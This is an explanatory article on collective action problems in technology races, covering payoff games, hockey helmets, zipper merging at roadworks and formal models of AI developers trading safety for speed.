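# Cooperation problems in technology races: why rivals cut corners on safety, and what merging traffic does and does not explain

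## What is a cooperation problem in a technology race?

A technology race is a competition to develop a product, where whoever finishes first gets the largest reward. A cooperation problem arises when all the competitors would gain if everyone took a precaution, but each expects to do better by skipping it. Social scientists also call this a collective action problem, and have studied it in whaling, labour unions, disarmament, ice hockey and, more recently, among artificial intelligence companies.

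Two developers, A and B, have rival versions of the same product. Each can release its version now or test it for six more months, which would catch most of the dangerous faults. If both test, they reach the market together with safer products. If both release now, they reach it together with faulty ones. If only one releases now, it wins most of the customers, and the other has paid for six months of testing with little to show for it. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

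| | B tests for six more months | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for six more months** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases now** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are arbitrary and have no unit. At first only their order matters, but their size also matters once a developer has to weigh the chances of different outcomes.

### Three games

Releasing is a dominant strategy for A, which means it gives A a better result whatever B does. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by releasing. B faces the same payoffs, so both release and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by testing.

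That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If one developer went back to testing while the other did not, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual testing is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by skipping the tests.

A game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked for the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners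 whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. Neither player has to be malicious or confused. The two developers could both understand the table, and even promise each other to test, and each would still gain by breaking the promise.

Small changes to the numbers produce a different problem. Suppose customers distrust untested products, so that releasing alone brings only 2 instead of 5. A developer with a careful rival now prefers to test (3 against 2), while a developer with a hasty rival still prefers to release (1 against 0). This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together. It has two equilibria, one with both testing and one with both releasing, and both developers prefer the one with testing. The obstacle is each developer's doubt that the other will test. With these numbers, A expects to do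 better by testing if it thinks the chance that B will test is above one half.

Suppose the payoff for releasing alone is 5 again, but two untested products on the market at once would cause an accident that ruins both firms, giving each a payoff of −2. This game is called chicken. Each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival, and each wants the other to give way by testing. Trust in the rival now discourages testing, because A does better by releasing if it thinks B is more likely than not to test.

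Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas also need different remedies. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Thomas Schelling (1973) separated problems whose solution enforces itself once people confidently expect it from problems that need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way of making each person's choice depend on everyone else's. The assurance game is of the self-enforcing kind, while a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement or a change in the payoffs.

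### Costs that fall on someone else

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. In the payoff table, A imposes one on B by switching from testing to releasing. A gains 2 and B loses 3 if B is testing, and A gains 1 and B loses 4 if B is releasing. Schelling defined the prisoner's dilemma in these terms, as a situation in which each player always gains from the same choice, but that choice harms the other player by more than the chooser gains.

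The table leaves out everyone except developers, which is a serious omission for safety. A buyer who learns that a product is dangerous can refuse to buy it or pay less, but a passer-by can do neither. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had bought the cars.

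Their AI examples follow the same pattern. Biased software for assessing defendants before trial harms the accused much more than whoever bought it. The people who profit from automation may be quite different from those who lose their jobs to it. Future generations cannot sue a company or switch to its competitors. Even where the law holds a company liable, an accident may cause losses too large for the company or its insurer to cover. Because the company cannot pay more than it owns, it has less reason to guard against such accidents.

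A developer with no rival could still spend too little on safety, because it would not suffer all the harm from a failure. Rivalry pushes spending lower still. An agreement that moves both developers from 1 to 3 undoes the harm they do to each other, but they may still settle on less safety than the people living with the product would choose.

### Why a shared interest is not enough

Even if both developers prefer 3 to 1, they may not get there. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group will not necessarily act on their common interest, even when every member is rational and all of them agree on the goal. Social scientists had long assumed that groups would act on a common interest much as a single person acts on their own.

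Olson's model case is an industry with many small firms selling the same product. All of them want a high price, but each also wants to sell more as long as another unit brings in more than it costs to make. When they all sell more, the price falls. A firm that held back its own output to prevent this would do even worse, because the price would fall just as far and the firm would have less to sell. Olson saw the same difficulty in paying for a lobby or a union, since members enjoy the result whether or not they contributed. He pointed out that even states, with patriotism and the law on their side, cannot rely on donations instead of taxes.

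The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that other scholars soon named this the "zero contribution thesis". The name is a little unfair to Olson, who made an exception for small groups. If a shared good is worth V to the whole group and costs C, a member who receives a fraction F of the benefit will pay for it alone whenever F × V is greater than C. Suppose a shared testing method is worth 100 to an industry and costs 20 to develop. A firm that gets 30 percent of the benefit comes out ahead even if it pays the full cost. Among a thousand equal firms, each would get 0.1, and none would pay. Small groups still tend to provide less than would be best for the group, because the largest member buys only as much as it wants for itself, and the others benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A race among a handful of developers is close to his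 small-group case, in which he expected some voluntary effort, but usually too little.

Schelling's hockey players are the best-known illustration of the gap between what people choose alone and what they would accept as a rule. In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green, a player for the Boston Bruins. When *Newsweek* then looked into why professionals still played without helmets, one unnamed player said that it was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) explains that a player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, or intimidate opponents more, which improves his team's odds. If every player does the same, no team gains an advantage, but all the players still face the extra risk.

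There is less evidence that players wanted a rule than the example's fame suggests. Schelling had only that one anonymous quotation. The Taipei Times column adds that players almost always favour helmet rules in secret ballots, but gives no source. An interview by Barry Abramson in *Hockey No Game for Sissies*, a magazine article of February 1971, is somewhat better evidence. In it, Alan Eagleson, who directed the players' association, said that a compulsory rule would put nobody at a disadvantage and that the overwhelming majority would accept it. But Eagleson was campaigning for helmets, and accepting a rule is weaker than asking for one. In the same article, the stars Bobby Orr and Brad Park dismissed helmets, and Green, who by then had a plastic plate in his head, wanted to stop wearing his helmet.

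It is also doubtful that hockey was a prisoner's dilemma. Some players did report that helmets were a handicap. Snepsts, one of the last to play bareheaded, told The Hockey News that he gave up on helmets because he could not hear well in them. But the star Bobby Hull gave vanity as the reason, and Schelling saw that a rule changes this motive. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing the one his league requires.

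Later events fit that reading. According to Abramson, about 20 players other than goalkeepers wore helmets in early 1971. *Helmet Holdouts* (Barry, 2019) reports that by the 1978–79 season only about 30 percent of the league still played without one. The rule making helmets compulsory came after that, in June 1979, and it let players who already had a professional contract opt out by signing a waiver. If going bareheaded had been a dominant strategy, helmets should not have spread to most of the league without a rule. This looks closer to an assurance game, in which each player who wore a helmet made it easier for the next to do so, although a run of frightening injuries may also have changed players' minds about the risk.

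### The problem as AI companies face it

Askell and colleagues apply this reasoning to companies that work on similar AI systems and prefer first place to second and second to third. If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, security and the study of its system's effects on society, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse. The rivals then have a reason to cut their own spending, which leads to a race to the bottom. Once all have cut, they hold roughly the places they would have held if none had, but each is building a riskier system. In the table, each has gone from 3 to 1. The cuts could go on until winning is barely worth anything to the winner. A company might even release a system that it would rather nobody had built, because it thinks a rival's victory would be worse.

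Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem more loosely than the prisoner's dilemma. They require only that each company believe defecting is in its interest, given what it expects the others to do. An older definition, which the philosopher Jon Elster derived from Schelling, required that defecting be the better choice regardless of what the others do. The looser definition also covers the assurance game between developers who distrust each other. This matters in practice because good evidence that a rival is testing could resolve an assurance game, but would not resolve a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In Askell and colleagues' analysis, the likelihood of cooperation depends on trust and on the four payoffs.

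Askell and colleagues say that a company cooperates when it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and defects when it lets that investment fall below that level. Development is responsible if most people would find the risks tolerable and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. Companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete. For example, two developers that both test for six more months can still compete for researchers and customers, and on the quality of their products. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the two-way choice is a simplification, because companies can take more or less care, can underspend without foreseeing the result, and may be unable to tell whether their rivals are keeping an agreement.

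The argument also holds only if being first is worth something. A leader may be able to patent its inventions or keep them secret, win customers who find it costly to switch, and get hold of scarce hardware, data and talent before others do. But latecomers can learn from the leader's research at little cost, and they enter with a clearer view of the market and the regulations. Askell and colleagues cite work that finds these benefits often outweigh those of going first. They make no prediction for AI, and present their analysis as a study of more pessimistic cases, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage. The same pressure can arise without a finishing line, when companies compete to stay ahead year after year, as long as several are in contention and nobody's lead is secure.

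In the table, the advantage of being first raises the payoff for releasing alone from below 3 to 5. Without it, the developers are in an assurance game. If a careful latecomer could also win customers back from a faulty early product, so that testing alone paid more than 1, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Outside forces can also make testing more attractive. Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and the market are the main reasons drug companies do not race to the bottom, because they make the companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

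### Rivalry that benefits the public

The same table describes a price war. Two firms can each hold a high price or undercut the other. Each earns 3 if both hold and 1 if both undercut. If only one undercuts, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each firm earns more by undercutting whatever the other does, so both undercut and end up poorer than if both had held. This is a cooperation problem for the firms, but their customers get lower prices. Askell and colleagues use the case to show that a collective action problem among companies can be good for the public, and they note that antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving such problems by fixing prices.

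Olson and Schelling both saw that a group's success may harm everyone else. Olson's example was the tariff, which helps the industry that lobbied for it and harms people who buy the product. Schelling remarked that the people struggling to organise might be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or conspirators building a monopoly.

Whether a failure to cooperate does harm depends on how it affects outsiders. Companies that compete by cutting prices save their customers money, but companies that compete by cutting safety work expose outsiders to risk, often without their knowledge. AI developers can do both at the same time, and a faster release may also give users something valuable sooner. The case for cooperation applies to competition that reduces testing and precaution, and it doesn't justify agreements on price. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because if two developers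 agree to test for six more months, each also avoids competition from the other's new product during that time.

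## What does merging traffic show about cutting in?

When roadworks close one of two lanes, all the cars have to use the other. Most drivers in the closing lane move over soon after they see the warning signs. A few drive past the queue and push in near the front, which traffic engineers call queue jumping. The harm this does depends on how full the road is and which rule the other drivers think applies.

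### What one driver gains and the others lose

Suppose 100 cars are waiting in a single line, and one passes the bottleneck every 2 seconds. The last driver pulls out, passes 50 cars in the empty lane and cuts in ahead of them. That driver gets through 100 seconds sooner, and each of the 50 cars behind gets through 2 seconds later. Together, those 50 cars lose the same 100 seconds that the driver gained. This may be unfair, but it doesn't add to the total waiting time, and the whole queue still clears in 200 seconds.

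Suppose the driver has to force a way in, so that someone brakes and no car passes through the bottleneck for 3 seconds. Each of the 50 cars behind now loses 5 seconds instead of 2, for a total of 250 seconds. The driver who cut in also loses the 3 seconds but still comes out 97 seconds ahead. Together, the 51 drivers have a net loss of 153 seconds.

If a driver passes k cars, each car takes t seconds to get through, and the forced entry causes a stall of s seconds, the driver saves kt − s seconds and the group loses (k + 1)s seconds in total. With the numbers above, the driver saves time as long as the stall is shorter than 100 seconds, but any stall leaves the group worse off. This fits Schelling's description of the prisoner's dilemma.

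If every driver forces a way in, each car takes 5 seconds and the queue clears in 500 seconds instead of 200, so the average wait is two and a half times as long. Drivers gain no places on average, because one can move up only by pushing another back. But a single driver who held back while the other 99 pushed in would do even worse, getting through last, after 497 seconds.

Real bottlenecks are slower than this one to begin with. Beacher, Fontaine and Garber (2004), in *Evaluation of the Late Merge Work Zone Traffic Control Strategy*, cite measurements that average 1,340 vehicles an hour where two lanes narrow to one, or about 2.7 seconds each. The case in which everyone pushes in is an exaggeration, because at 5 seconds a car the road would carry only 720 cars an hour, far fewer than any average they list. They also report about 20 forced merges an hour under standard signs. If each stalled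 the road for 3 seconds, the road would lose one minute an hour. The loss would be greater if each car that braked made the one behind it brake harder, which depends on how closely the cars are packed.

### Simulated junctions

Nakata, Yamauchi and colleagues (2010), in *Dilemma game structure hidden in traffic flow at a bottleneck*, simulated a road on which two lanes become one. They used a cellular automaton, a model that divides the road into cells that each hold at most one car and moves the cars forward in steps by simple, partly random rules. Drivers are either cooperators, who always drive in the lane that stays open, or defectors, who drive in whichever lane is emptier. Defectors in the closing lane push into the other lane just before theirs ends.

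Nakata and colleagues found a prisoner's dilemma with many players in fairly dense traffic. The defectors' late entries produced a heavier jam and made the road less efficient for everyone. One of the states in which this happened is called metastable, because traffic still flows well but is packed so tightly that a small disturbance can jam it. Four years later, in *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues summed up the group's work on junctions. They reported a dilemma at high density, but none when traffic flowed freely or had already jammed.

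They then tried the same approach on a two-lane loop with no lane closure, where cooperators stay in their lane and defectors change lanes to get ahead. The densities they give apply to an ordinary road, not a merge, but they show why a dilemma might appear at some densities and not others. On a scale where 1 is a full road, changing lanes made no difference at a density of 0.1, because most cars were already travelling at top speed. At 0.211 there was a clear prisoner's dilemma: drivers who changed lanes always went faster than those who did not, but the traffic as a whole flowed best when nobody changed. At 0.6 the road had jammed, and a driver who filled a small gap helped everyone.

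The boundaries between these cases are irregular. A weak dilemma appeared at 0.155 but was gone at 0.179, where lane changing was again best for everyone. At 0.194 another version of the dilemma appeared, in which traffic flowed best with a mixture of the two types. So even in a simple model, whether changing lanes is harmless, selfish or helpful depends on how many other cars are around.

The junction model omits an important type of driver, one who uses the closing lane to its end and then takes turns with the cars alongside. In the model, anyone who uses that lane late counts as a defector. This may explain why Nakata and colleagues propose that drivers in the open lane firmly refuse to let anyone in, though many American road agencies now ask drivers to do nearly the opposite.

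### The zipper merge

In a zipper merge, which engineers also call a late merge, drivers use both lanes up to the point where one closes and then take turns. The Pennsylvania Department of Transportation introduced it to reduce aggressive driving at merge points. It put up signs a mile and a half before the closure to ask drivers to use both lanes, and more at the merge to ask them to take turns.

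If the 100 cars form two lines of 50, the queue is half as long, but the bottleneck still lets through one car every 2 seconds, so the last driver still waits 200 seconds. Any saving in total time has to come from smoother merging. However, drivers no longer have an empty lane they can use to pass 50 cars, and nobody needs to force a way in if the drivers at the front alternate.

State agencies and university engineers have tested the rule at real roadworks. The trials in the table below come from the review by Beacher and colleagues, a 2008 leaflet by Minnesota's transport department, Mn/DOT's *LATE MERGE … the ZIPPER SYSTEM*, and the Smart Work Zone Deployment Initiative's *Improving the Effectiveness of Zipper Merge Lane Control in Freeway Work Zones*, a 2024 report funded by nine US states. A dash means the source gives no figure.

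| Trial | Queue | Traffic getting through | Conflicts or crashes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's late merge, two lanes to one | 50% shorter | 1,730 cars an hour, against 1,460 with standard signs | 75% fewer forced merges | Beacher and colleagues |
| Texas, three lanes to two | 6,000 feet, down from 7,800 | Congestion began 14 minutes later | – | Beacher and colleagues |
| Virginia, two lanes to one | Less time in the queue, but not a statistically significant change | Slightly more, but not a statistically significant change | – | Beacher and colleagues |
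| Minnesota, several sites | Commonly 40% shorter, at most 50% | No change in travel time | Much less road rage, by the agency's own account | Mn/DOT |
| Michigan, two lanes to one | – | More than at a comparison site | No significant difference in crashes | Smart Work Zone Deployment Initiative |
| Florida | – | No significant gain | – | Smart Work Zone Deployment Initiative |
| Kansas | – | – | Three fewer crashes a week than at a similar site nearby | Smart Work Zone Deployment Initiative |

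The shorter queues are the most believable result, since the same cars take up less road in two lines than in one. They also matter to people who are not going through the roadworks, because a long queue can block the junctions behind it. In Minnesota's figures, the queue is up to half as long and the travel time is the same, which is close to what splitting one line into two should produce.

The evidence that more cars get through is weaker. The Pennsylvania figures come from only four days of video. The Texas trial compared a single day under each arrangement, and the queue may have been shorter on the second day because the workers reopened the lane early. In Michigan, Datta, Hartner and Grillo had no measurements from before the trial, so they used a stretch of another closure as a control. In Missouri, engineers planned to compare two weeks of early merging with two weeks of late merging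 in October 2023, but the comparison failed because the electronic signs never switched to the late-merge messages.

Beacher and colleagues also ran computer simulations in which nearly every driver obeyed the signs. When three lanes narrowed to one, the late merge let through 1,285 vehicles an hour and the standard merge 1,154. When two lanes narrowed to one, there was almost no difference, with 1,274 vehicles an hour for the late merge and 1,269 for the standard merge. Trucks made the late merge more useful at these two-to-one closures, because a truck pulls away slowly and leaves a gap in front of it that a car from the other lane can fill. Beacher and colleagues therefore recommended the late merge there only if heavy vehicles made up at least a fifth of the traffic.

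Actual drivers were less cooperative. At the Virginia site, more of them used the closing lane after the signs went up, but they took turns less readily than the researchers had hoped. Some, especially truck drivers, kept straddling both lanes to stop others from passing. In a Maryland trial, Kang, Chang and Paracha found that a late-merge system could let more traffic through than the usual arrangement, but warned that it could cause excessive traffic conflicts if its messages clashed with the ordinary warning signs.

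Early merging does little harm when traffic is light. At one Michigan site with about 940 vehicles an hour, less than 15 percent of the traffic used the closing lane, and the early merging caused no noticeable problems. Mn/DOT advises drivers to move over early when traffic is light and fast, because a last-moment merge at high speed is dangerous.

### Two rules for the same lane

While Pennsylvania was asking drivers to fill both lanes, Indiana was trying to keep them out of the closing one. When sensors detected a queue, Indiana's system switched on signs further back that read DO NOT PASS WHEN FLASHING. Driving past the queue, which Pennsylvania instructed drivers to do, was illegal in Indiana while the signs flashed.

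Both rules seem to reduce conflict. When researchers from Wayne State University tested the Indiana system in Michigan, the number of aggressive manoeuvres in the peak hour fell from 73 to 33. Pennsylvania's rule cut forced merges by three quarters, as the table shows. The two studies counted different things on different roads, so they don't show which rule is better. Some evidence suggests that Indiana's rule reduces traffic flow more than Pennsylvania's. A Purdue University study found that it reduced capacity by 5 percent, but attributed this to drivers' unfamiliarity with the system, and another study found a small improvement. If either rule can reduce conflict, much of the trouble comes from drivers following different rules on the same road.

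What counts as cooperation depends on how drivers are expected to merge. Where the zipper merge is the rule, a driver who stays in the closing lane to the end and then takes a turn is cooperating. A driver who moves over a mile early is probably trying to be polite, but makes the single line longer and leaves an empty lane for others to speed down, so early mergers help create the opportunity for the queue jumping they resent. If drivers expect each other to merge early, however, someone who drives to the end of the closing lane gets ahead of people who gave up the chance to do the same.

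A merge with a settled rule therefore looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. Drivers have little reason to leave the closing lane early if they expect the others to fill both lanes and alternate, but they have good reason to if they expect a solid line of cars that won't let anyone in. Some temptation remains, since a driver at the front can still go out of turn, but that gains one place instead of 50.

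Drivers who try to enforce the wrong rule can make traffic worse. McCoy and Pesti, in *Dynamic Late Merge Control Concept for Work Zones on Rural Interstate Highways*, describe some drivers squeezing in at the head of the queue while others straddle the centre line, or travel slowly side by side, to keep them back, presumably to defend the queue against cheats. Beacher and colleagues point out that large gaps often open in front of the blockers, which may reduce the number of cars that get through. This also counts against Nakata and colleagues' proposal that drivers should refuse to let anyone in, at least if they do it by blocking both lanes. In Minnesota, drivers may legally use the closing lane until a sign orders them to merge, but blocking a lane is illegal.

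Mn/DOT thinks the difficulty is mainly that drivers grew up believing they should move over at the first warning, so they see anyone who doesn't as being in the wrong. On a rural stretch of Interstate 35, the agency put up signs with no sensors or electronics, asking drivers to use both lanes during backups. Drivers recognised the backups for themselves and formed two lines. The agency says they liked being told that this was allowed.

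Sun, Edara and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Work Zone Zipper Merge Using Federated Driving Simulators*, tested how much a short explanation changed the way 50 licensed Missouri drivers merged in a driving simulator. Over 60 percent of them did not know what a zipper merge was. Before the explanation, the drivers merged on average 1,834 feet before the roadworks. Afterwards, they waited until they were 1,087 feet away. More than 80 percent agreed that the zipper merge was a good idea. This was an easy test, though, because the drivers had just heard the explanation and there were no real drivers in the other lane to get angry.

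The same drivers disagreed about what one of the zipper merge signs meant. Forty-two percent said they should merge on reaching the roadworks, 10 percent said they should merge at once, and 26 percent said they should follow everyone else. The other 22 percent did not understand the sign. Following everyone else is a sensible way to avoid conflict, but drivers who do so will keep to the old habit for as long as most others do.

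The Smart Work Zone Deployment Initiative surveyed 1,050 drivers in nine states. Asked whether they were comfortable with merging early or with the zipper merge, 79 percent chose merging early. Only 25 percent thought the zipper merge was safer, and 32 percent thought it was better at reducing congestion. The researchers suggest that people may feel that cars in the closing lane are "cutting" in front of them, but they did not ask about this directly.

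Their other questions give some support to that guess. Respondents were asked what they would do if a car in the closing lane tried to move in ahead of them. The odds that they would speed up to block it, instead of carrying on at the same speed, were about twice as high near the closure as far back from it, even when the signs told everyone to merge at the closure. People who already knew the zipper merge were less likely than others to say they would block the car or slow down for it, and more likely to say they would carry on at the same speed. These answers are only about imagined situations, and more than two thirds of the respondents were women and about half were 55 or older. Still, the answers suggest that many drivers go on treating a late merge as cutting in after the official rule has changed.

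### Developers in the queue

In this analogy, the cars are AI developers and the places in the queue are places in the race. Forcing a way in corresponds to getting ahead by skipping safety work, and the stalled bottleneck corresponds to the harm they all share when this goes wrong. A developer can come out ahead, as the driver did by 97 seconds, even though the group loses more than that developer gains. If every developer skips safety work, they all take on extra risk without improving their places on average. In Askell and colleagues' terms, cutting in is defecting, so developers, like drivers, first need some agreement about what conduct is acceptable. The analogy is only partial, not least because every car in the queue eventually gets through.

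## How much safety does a race cost, and what makes it worse?

In the payoff table, a developer either tests for six more months or releases at once. A real developer could also test for one month or three, so the table cannot show how much a race would reduce safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each competitor choose its own level of safety and worked out which level it would choose. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2016. Several later models build on it, and some reach opposite conclusions.

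### Two teams and a lead

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

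A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's system succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e, the team's enmity, is how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing team can win only by going below s − d. Its system would then be safe with a probability of almost s − d, so that is what undercutting is worth to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Undercutting pays when

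s − d > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > d/e.

The leader cannot hold a safety level above d/e, where d is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, because the trailing team would undercut it. It has no reason to go below d/e, since it already wins at that level and less safety would only make its own system more dangerous. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it chooses complete safety. Otherwise it settles at d/e, and the chance of disaster is 1 − d/e.

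With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity falls to 0.25, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20 percent.

The teams could reach this point in small steps. If both start at complete safety, the leader wins and gets 1, while the trailing team gets 0.5. The trailing team can do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which puts it in front. The leader then cuts its own safety enough to regain first place, the trailing team cuts again, and so on. The cuts stop when the leader reaches 0.4. To win from there, the trailing team would have to go below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of at most 0.2, no more than the 0.5 × 0.4 it gets by losing. The leader still wins, but its payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4 and the trailing team's from 0.5 to 0.2.

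Armstrong and colleagues give the result d/e without most of these steps. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general model that reproduces it as a special case, including the 0.2 at which the trailing team ends up.

The formula is more useful for showing what the risk depends on than for forecasting a figure such as the 60 percent, because nobody can measure a developer's lead in the same units as its precautions, or knows that each unit of safety lowers the score by exactly one unit. The teams partly control one of the factors, enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

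Sharing the prize would also lower the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a similar race between firms that agree to share very large profits. In the two-team example, suppose the winner must give 0.1 of its prize to the loser. Winning safely is now worth 0.9, and losing to a safe rival is worth 0.6 instead of 0.5. The trailing team undercuts only if the leader's safety is above 0.6, so the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 40 percent.

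The effect of enmity has held up better than any other result in the original paper. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that enmity lowers safety, and in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), more enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

### What the teams know about each other

The two teams in the example knew exactly how far apart they were. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not know even that. They thought AI research at the time was close to the last case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

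The comparison assumes that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a ceiling, µ. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so when µ is high, cutting corners matters little compared with capability.

If a team knows neither its own capability nor its rivals', lowering its safety level s by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. But with n teams it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and then its system is more dangerous by x. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability c chooses c/(1 + e(n − 1)), so weak teams take the most risk. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses d/e, as before, where d is its lead over the second team. In all three cases safety cannot go above 1.

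The table below gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when enmity is 0.5.

| Ceiling on capability (µ) | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

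In every row, the risk is lowest, or tied for lowest, when teams know no one's capability, including their own. It is less clear whether knowing rivals' capabilities as well as one's own increases the risk. When µ is 4, five teams that know every capability have a 27 percent chance of disaster, against 4 percent if each knows only its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely when capability varies a lot. A team that knows its rivals' capabilities also takes risks when it is strong and another strong team is close behind, which happens much more often than all the teams being weak.

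When µ is 1, the order is reversed, because most teams are weak enough to cut corners whatever they know about the others, while a leader that knows it is ahead can use its lead to be careful. So the paper's formulas don't fully support its summary claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other. The paper itself notes that full information can be safer when both µ and enmity are low.

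Luck weakens the conclusion further. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states racing for a military technology, and give the state with the lower score some chance of winning. A state whose score is higher by g wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each state is equally likely to win. With g = 0.2, the state in front wins 73 percent of the time when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20.

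They find that making rivals' capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, the switch comes at m = 6. Two states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut corners if a tiny advantage wins the race, but much less reason if it only slightly improves their odds. Secrecy does less to change the behaviour of a state that knows it is weak, so the risk under secrecy falls more slowly as luck becomes more important.

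Emery-Xu and colleagues match historical cases to the four combinations of secrecy and distance between rivals. They count the space race as close and public, and therefore risky. The United States launched its first satellite only four months after Sputnik. They also count a wide gap kept secret as risky, and their example is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, the US Air Force believed the claims, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa's hidden nuclear programme and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as examples of the two safer combinations.

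These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. The missile figures measure how many weapons each side built, not how much safety work it skipped. Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that the atomic bomb project took more risks as its prospects became clearer. They had been very uncertain as late as 1939–40, when estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. But by 1942 the United States was also at war, which could explain the increased risk-taking just as well.

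Knowing a rival's strength is different from being able to see and respond to what it does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time. If a firm can hide its newest models until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can agree on a safe pace only if the rival can react soon enough. More information makes this race safer because each firm can respond to what the other does, as in repeated play, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once.

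Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes further and supposes that every developer publishes its capability research immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so the developers slow to the pace that would be best for them jointly. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this because it is delayed, leaves some research private and helps foreign rivals.

### Does each extra rival add danger?

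In the table above, going from two teams to five usually raises the risk, often by a lot. It lowers the risk only when µ is 4 and each team knows just its own capability, because with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

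More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each firm can then do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on computing power could therefore make development less safe in an industry with few firms.

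A year earlier, one of the same economists had found nearly the opposite. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the danger is greatest with two competitors, and adding more makes each of them less reckless. Developers choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least careful developer. As a result, all developers choose the same level of restriction in equilibrium, and the one that most wants to win determines what that level can be.

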